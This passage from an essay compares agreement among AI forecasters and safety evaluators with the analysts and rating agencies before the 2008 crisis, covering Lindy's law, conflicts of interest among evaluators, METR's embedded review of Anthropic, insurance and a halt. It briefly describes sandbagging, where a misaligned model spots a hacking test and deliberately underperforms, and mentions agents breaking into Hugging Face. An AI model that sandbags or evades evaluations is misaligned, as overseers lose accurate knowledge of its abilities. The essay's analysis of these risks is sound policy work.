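Defenders of the field reply that its members argue constantly and in public. A post on the movement's own forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, criticized forecasts of imminent general AI as stories and improvised models, and compared them to politicians' optimistic budgets for railway projects. One commenter objected that the post itself relied on two blog posts. Another asked what would count as evidence, and pointed out that doing nothing is also a decision.

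Such exchanges, like the tournament's failure to converge, suggest that the community does not merely repeat a consensus. But people can disagree about a conclusion while relying on the same evidence. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that enthusiasm over reasoning models gave way to doubt in 2025 when their gains in mathematics and programming did not spread to messier work. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected date of general AI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Forecasters had good reason to respond to the same news and could have done so without copying one another, but if they misread it, they all did so together. Wiblin was not confident that the reasons for the shift were right.

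Researchers also disagree about what to do. In 2023, about 35 per cent of Grace and colleagues' respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic, and 38 per cent said faster progress would. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a November survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted, but the two surveys used different questions.

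### Evidence of independent judgment

Researchers could measure copying by showing half of a random sample of AI researchers the previous survey's median before asking everyone for an estimate. If only that half's answers cluster around the old median, later surveys are partly repeating earlier ones. Similar answers from both halves would suggest that AI researchers do not simply anchor on the published number.

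Forecasters could also list the evidence that most influenced their estimates. Their agreement adds little evidence beyond METR's graph itself if 80 out of 100 name that graph, but much more if they reach similar estimates from chip supply, laboratory tests and the record of past technologies.

A funder could test whether specialists' agreement reflects knowledge or selection by paying randomly chosen experts from other fields to study the best arguments on both sides for several months. These experts would record one estimate before they start and another before they meet one another. If most of them revise their estimates towards the specialists', the specialists' agreement probably reflects what they know, but if most keep their original estimates, selection becomes the better explanation.

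People who treat the median expert forecast of AI progress as roughly right should also say what results would change their minds. Suppose a panel forecasts ten developments in separate areas of AI. If progress is as likely to exceed each median forecast as to fall short of it, and the results are independent, nine or more would fall on the same side of the medians only about 2 per cent of the time. If that happens, people should stop using that panel's median as their central estimate. Critics who dismiss expert forecasts should change their minds if the results fall on both sides of the medians and the medians are more accurate than a simple trend line.

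## How far the comparison with 2008 holds

Mortgage analysts in 2005 were experts who largely agreed, and most of them were wrong in the same direction. Their value as a precedent for AI depends on how closely the assumptions in the two cases match. Belief in rising house prices resembles belief in continued scaling, credit ratings resemble dangerous-capability evaluations, and the "contained" subprime losses of early 2007 resemble the AI incidents of 2026. The closest match is between ratings and evaluations. House prices and scaling match least well, because many people who expect scaling to continue are alarmed by the prospect.

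### House prices and scaling

Both trends partly reinforced themselves. Rising house prices kept defaults low, so lenders kept lending and prices rose further. In AI, better models attract money for larger data centres and now do some of the research behind their successors. Such a loop can keep a trend going long after sceptics expect it to end, but it can also reverse. When house prices fell, lenders withdrew, which left fewer buyers and pushed prices down further. Investors could withdraw from AI in the same way, although existing models would keep their abilities.

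The incentives are only partly alike. Mortgage lenders needed house prices to rise, and AI companies raise money on the expectation of progress. But nearly everyone who believed house prices would keep rising found the belief comforting, so they had little reason to question it. Many safety researchers who expect scaling to keep improving AI wish it would stop. They may gain attention or funding from their warnings, but wishful thinking doesn't explain their belief.

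The two assumptions also differ in what happens if they are wrong. When house prices fell, people who had counted on them not to fall lost money, and their losses brought down banks. If scaling stopped, investors would lose money, but future models would pose less danger. The AI counterpart of "prices will not fall" is therefore the expectation that progress will soon level off, because it lets people put off precautions.

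### A 3 per cent chance of a fall

Under Lindy's law, which Scott Alexander applied to scaling, a trend that has lasted T years has a T/(T + t) chance of lasting at least t more. If national house prices had gone 70 years without an annual fall by the end of 2005, the law would have put the chance of a fall in the next two years at 2/72, or 2.8 per cent, and prices fell in 2007.

The 70-year figure is less well supported than it sounds. The Associated Press (2008) reported that the median price of a single-family home fell 1.8 per cent in 2007, the first annual fall in the National Association of Realtors' records, which began in 1968. CNNMoney (2008) gave a fall of 1.3 per cent for all homes. The longer period comes from the association's chief economist, who thought prices had probably not fallen for a whole year since the Great Depression.

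Nobody could check that properly at the time. Consistent annual sales prices for American cities began only in 1975, according to *The Price of Housing in the United States, 1890–2006* (Lyons, Shertzer and colleagues, 2024). Robert Shiller's national series went back to 1890, but it relied on one retrospective survey for everything before 1934. Lyons and colleagues built a new series from 2.7 million newspaper listings in 30 cities. It shows prices rising 70 per cent over the 1920s and collapsing in the Depression, a cycle missing from Shiller's data. Analysts who consulted Shiller's series, the standard history in 2005, would have missed the best precedent for the coming crash.

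Adjusting for inflation shortens the run much further. The quarterly figures in Global Property Guide's *United States House Price Index / Monthly (National)* show that real prices fell throughout 1991 and ended 1996 slightly lower than they started the year.

| Record used at the end of 2005 | Years without an annual fall | Chance of a fall within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Prices since the Great Depression | about 70 | 2.8% |
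| Realtors' records since 1968 | 37 | 5.1% |
| Prices after inflation | 9 | 18% |

The same rule, applied to the same market on the same day, gives odds that differ more than sixfold depending on the series used, and it provides no basis for choosing one. It also depends only on the age of the trend, so it leaves out evidence such as the ratio of rents to house prices. Lyons and colleagues found that a year's rent fell from about 8 per cent of a home's price in the early twentieth century to 3 per cent in 2006. Longer mortgages and smaller down payments explain part of this fall, so the low ratio was a warning of a bubble but not proof of one.

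The crash does not refute Lindy's law. Under the law, a trend that has lasted 70 years has a 1 in 36 chance of ending within two years. Among 36 unrelated trends of that age, one would end in that time on average, and there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one would. The trend in house prices is famous because it ended. A fair test would list trends in advance and count how many continued. For the same reason, the crash is not evidence that scaling is about to stop.

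The 2008 crisis is better evidence about how people come to rely on a trend. A 3 per cent chance of losing is acceptable to someone who can afford the loss, but banks had treated the chance as close to zero and relied on that assumption for AAA ratings and insurance contracts. People who follow the scaling trend have less excuse for doing this, because under Lindy's law a seven-year-old trend has a 22 per cent chance of ending within two years. Anyone who relies on that rule should be much less sure of scaling than the analysts were of house prices.

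### Ratings and evaluations

Standard & Poor's had a 26-year record in which its AAA mortgage securities almost never defaulted, whereas developers have tested AI models for dangerous capabilities for about three years and have no confirmed case of averting a catastrophe. The ratings record misled investors because it came from years when house prices mostly rose. Evaluators have a similar problem, since all their experience comes from models too weak to cause a catastrophe.

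Ratings still carried some information about risk. The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) finds that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years than lower-rated ones, even among mortgage bonds and CDOs. The agencies ranked securities roughly correctly but misjudged their overall risk.

Evaluations may have the same strength and weakness. They are good at showing that one model is better at hacking than another, but much worse at showing that either is below the level at which it becomes dangerous. That ranking is enough for a customer choosing between models, but not for deciding whether to release one.

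Evaluations are less reliable than bond ratings because a model, unlike a bond, may be able to affect its own result. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a misaligned model might recognise a test of its hacking ability and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers can sometimes counter this by training the model on examples of the task, but not when the ability exceeds any human's, because nobody can supply the examples.

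### Who pays the examiner

Rating agencies used to charge investors, but others could use a rating without buying it. Charging the firms they rated instead solved that problem and also gave the agencies access to information that was not public. Bush, in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*, dates this change to the late 1960s and early 1970s.

AI evaluators need access even more than rating agencies did, because only the developer has an unreleased model. Developers usually run the tests themselves, as if a bank rated its own bonds and then invited an agency to comment. This conflict of interest is more direct than the one in the mortgage market.

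The outside evaluators are in some ways more independent than the rating agencies were. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment in the autumn of 2026, though it got free use of Anthropic's models. METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its May review of the February risk report, METR (2026) objected that a staff survey Anthropic relied on provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were poorly framed. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

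New laws could make AI testing more like credit rating. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, examines plans for governments to license private verifiers, which developers would typically choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers, and Connecticut has set up a pilot with up to five. Weil expects developers to shop around for the most lenient verifier, as issuers did with ratings. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but officials would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments, and the plans exist largely because officials lack that expertise.

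Issuers also paid for the ratings of the AAA mortgage bonds that held up, so payment probably doesn't fully explain why other ratings failed. An evaluator of frontier AI with no conflict of interest could still be misled by bad risk models and missing data, as the CDO analysts were.

### "Contained" losses and early incidents

Subprime losses were small when Ben Bernanke expected them to be contained, and the AI break-ins of 2026 also did limited damage. In both cases, outsiders relied on the firms involved to learn how much had gone wrong. AI companies have sometimes been slow to disclose incidents. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) notes that OpenAI seems to have known about one for months before it became public.

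The pressure to sound calm was stronger in 2007 than it is in AI today, because an alarming statement from the Federal Reserve could have frightened lenders. AI companies have mixed motives, since an alarming incident invites regulation but also advertises how capable a model is. This means that when they express alarm in public, they are no more trustworthy than the bankers who sounded calm.

Small losses on subprime loans spread and grew in 2007 because banks depended on one another for funding and stopped trusting each other. AI has no established equivalent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did not make other companies' agents more likely to do the same, and OpenAI could stop them once it noticed. A larger failure would most likely come through shared models. If thousands of organisations run copies of one model, a flaw in one copy may be present in all, just as falling house prices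 hit all the BBB tranches together. The damage from the first incident would then be a poor guide to the damage from the next.

### Prices, critics and second chances

Investors in 2007 could bet against mortgages at a public price, and the index for risky subprime bonds showed trouble months before the wider crisis. People who doubt a developer's safety claims have nothing comparable. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge based on an index of its safety practices.

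The proposal compares that index to a credit rating, and the index could go wrong in the same ways. Market prices gave an imperfect warning of the 2008 crisis, since they moved only after lenders had made most of the bad loans. No market could price human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect a payout.

Finance also had long data series, but they were of limited use. Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, note that a typical OECD country suffers a systemic crisis in one year out of 43, and that every crisis differs in its details. They class the worst as uncertain in Frank Knight's sense. Banks had data on millions of loans but almost none on a national fall in house prices. AI evaluators similarly have hundreds of thousands of test runs but no catastrophe to compare them with.

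AI's critics are much more prominent than the critics of mortgage lending were. The head of a leading developer has called for the industry to slow down, and members of Congress have proposed a ban on superintelligence. Federal Reserve economists could find no bank report from 2005 or 2006 that pieced together the whole problem. An AI disaster would surprise far fewer people than the crash did. But people may be no better prepared, because a company that takes a warning seriously may still race if it expects its rivals to.

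The most important difference is that people can repair the damage after a financial crisis. The US government rescued AIG, and regulators wrote new rules. Trout (2024) observes that governments are "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning that, like a bankrupt company, they could not pay for the harm. Some AI harms would be small enough to learn from, as those of 2026 were, but an irreversible harm would leave no chance to correct the convention that failed.

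### What replaced the failed conventions

After 2008, regulators stopped depending so heavily on the forecast that house prices would hold. In a stress test, they describe a severe recession, usually with a large fall in house prices, and calculate whether each bank would survive it. Nobody has to agree on how likely the recession is. The Federal Reserve's first stress test, in 2009, covered the 19 largest American bank groups and found that ten needed a total of about $75 billion more capital.

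The international rules known as Basel III made banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Regulators also began scoring banks on how much damage their failure would do to the global financial system. Chatham House, a British policy institute, notes that a score above a set threshold automatically brings closer supervision, extra planning and a capital surcharge. This is a working example of a breaking condition, because the consequence follows without a new debate about whether the bank looks safe.

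These reforms partly worked. Danielsson and Uthemann note that some of the banks with the highest stated capital before 2008 failed because that capital was illusory or insufficient, and they expect banks to keep finding ways around new rules. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 after valuing government bonds on its books at their purchase price, which hid its losses as interest rates rose. Regulators usually learn which data matter only after a crisis, so the tests are best at detecting the problems that caused the previous one.

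Rating reform achieved less. In 2010 Congress considered having the Securities and Exchange Commission assign rating agencies to issuers, so that issuers could not pick the agency likely to rate them best. Mother Jones (2010) objected that if three agencies were each guaranteed a third of the business at a fixed price, they would hire the cheapest analysts they could. Issuers still choose and pay the agencies. The Progressive Policy Institute defends this arrangement on the grounds that no alternative has been shown to do better. The Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* calls the agencies the financial system's weakest link despite the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law.

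The same worries have returned in private credit, lending by investment funds rather than banks. Segram, in *The Rating Reforms Needed to Tackle Private Credit's Vulnerabilities*, cites research suggesting that privately rated bonds run into trouble twice as often as public bonds with the same grade.

Chatham House thinks the response to the 2008 crisis was possible because central banks and finance ministries already existed, all the major economies suffered at once, and experts agreed on how the losses had spread. An AI crisis might meet none of these conditions, so Chatham House recommends building the institutions beforehand.

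### Making developers justify their assumptions

Barnett and Thiergart have proposed that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations whenever they argue that a model is safe. A developer might have to explain why a test resembles a real attack, or why an easier skill should appear before the dangerous one. Such questions can reveal a lot. In March 2007, an investor's questions got Fitch to explain how much its ratings model depended on rising house prices.

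The main objection is that some of the assumptions may be impossible to justify. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that testers can show they have drawn out a model's full ability, or that early signs will appear in time. A regulator would then have to reject every model or accept well-written justifications without enough evidence. The rule still seems worth having for misuse by amateurs, where testers can produce evidence that they are better than the attackers, but for systems acting on their own it comes close to a de facto halt.

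### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Each year the US Treasury describes a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail and asks insurers to calculate their losses. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time. Almost all relevant insurers take part, because the law has required it since 2017, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

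A Treasury exercise for AI would, like a stress test, let insurers estimate what a disaster would cost without agreeing on its probability. In 2005, Lehman's analysts estimated the cost of a fall in house prices fairly well but badly misjudged its probability. The exercise would therefore produce better damage figures but leave open the harder question of how likely the disaster is.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge the main objection, that an AI catastrophe could be global and set off further disasters, so a scenario precise enough for insurers to price might miss most of the harm. They reply that people also considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and that nobody will know which AI scenarios are workable until insurers try some.

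Weil would go further and make developers buy liability insurance, so that an insurer that judges a model safe loses money if it is not. Fire insurers had this incentive in 1894, when they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories to test electrical equipment. The incentive weakens when losses could exceed what the insurer can pay, as with the protection AIG sold before the 2008 crisis. Suppose an insurer has $50 billion and covers a developer with a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the insurer can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $500 million. The premium would reflect a hundredth of the expected damage.

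Weil accepts this limit and wants other tools for the worst cases, including public oversight and shared liability among developers. Insurance might also develop too slowly. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed ways to check what their customers were doing. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whom LawAI quotes in a reply, doubt that insurers will price AI risks in a way that makes developers safer. LawAI concedes that many things would have to happen first.

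### Assessors inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company shows some outside evaluators evidence it will not publish and has them report their conclusions, because some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with access to its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

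METR's November assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research was a large test of this approach. Bot Mutiny reports that METR spent eleven weeks on it with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, staffing and benchmark scores. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4, which may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

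Outsiders can check little beyond that index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that the redactions had happened, and METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing, which buyers of AAA bonds usually did not know.

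Access did reveal something the public would otherwise have missed. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, and it considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The difference matters because a doubled pace is part of Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration. According to Mowshowitz, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold.

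The main objection is that METR has no power over Anthropic. Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Gyges also points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR, by its own account, works in a building that hosts some of them. An auditor with such ties to a client might have to step aside.

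METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that these ties have not silenced it. But METR still lacks a bank supervisor's power to demand documents and impose penalties. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full evidence. That would legally compel disclosure for one report, while a permanent regulator could do so for every report.

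### A halt

The reforms after 2008 let banks keep lending but made them hold larger buffers, which works when the loss is money. Supporters of a halt to frontier development argue that no buffer can cover an irreversible loss, so developers should stop until somebody can show that the next model is safe. Barnett and Thiergart's work gives them some support, because it treats evaluations as a sign of the latest point at which people must act, not as permission to continue until then.

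The usual objection to a halt is that it would fail unless every leading developer joined, and that the United States and China could not verify each other's compliance. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Felix Choussat answers that both countries could give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies, without waiting for new technology to make a deal cheat-proof.

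The redactions in METR's assessment show how hard that would be, because Chinese auditors might need to see much of the material that Anthropic withheld to avoid helping its competitors. Governments could limit what inspectors take away, as arms-control treaties do, but they would have to agree on those limits before a halt began. A halt would also delay any benefits from the models, unnecessarily if the danger turned out to be small.
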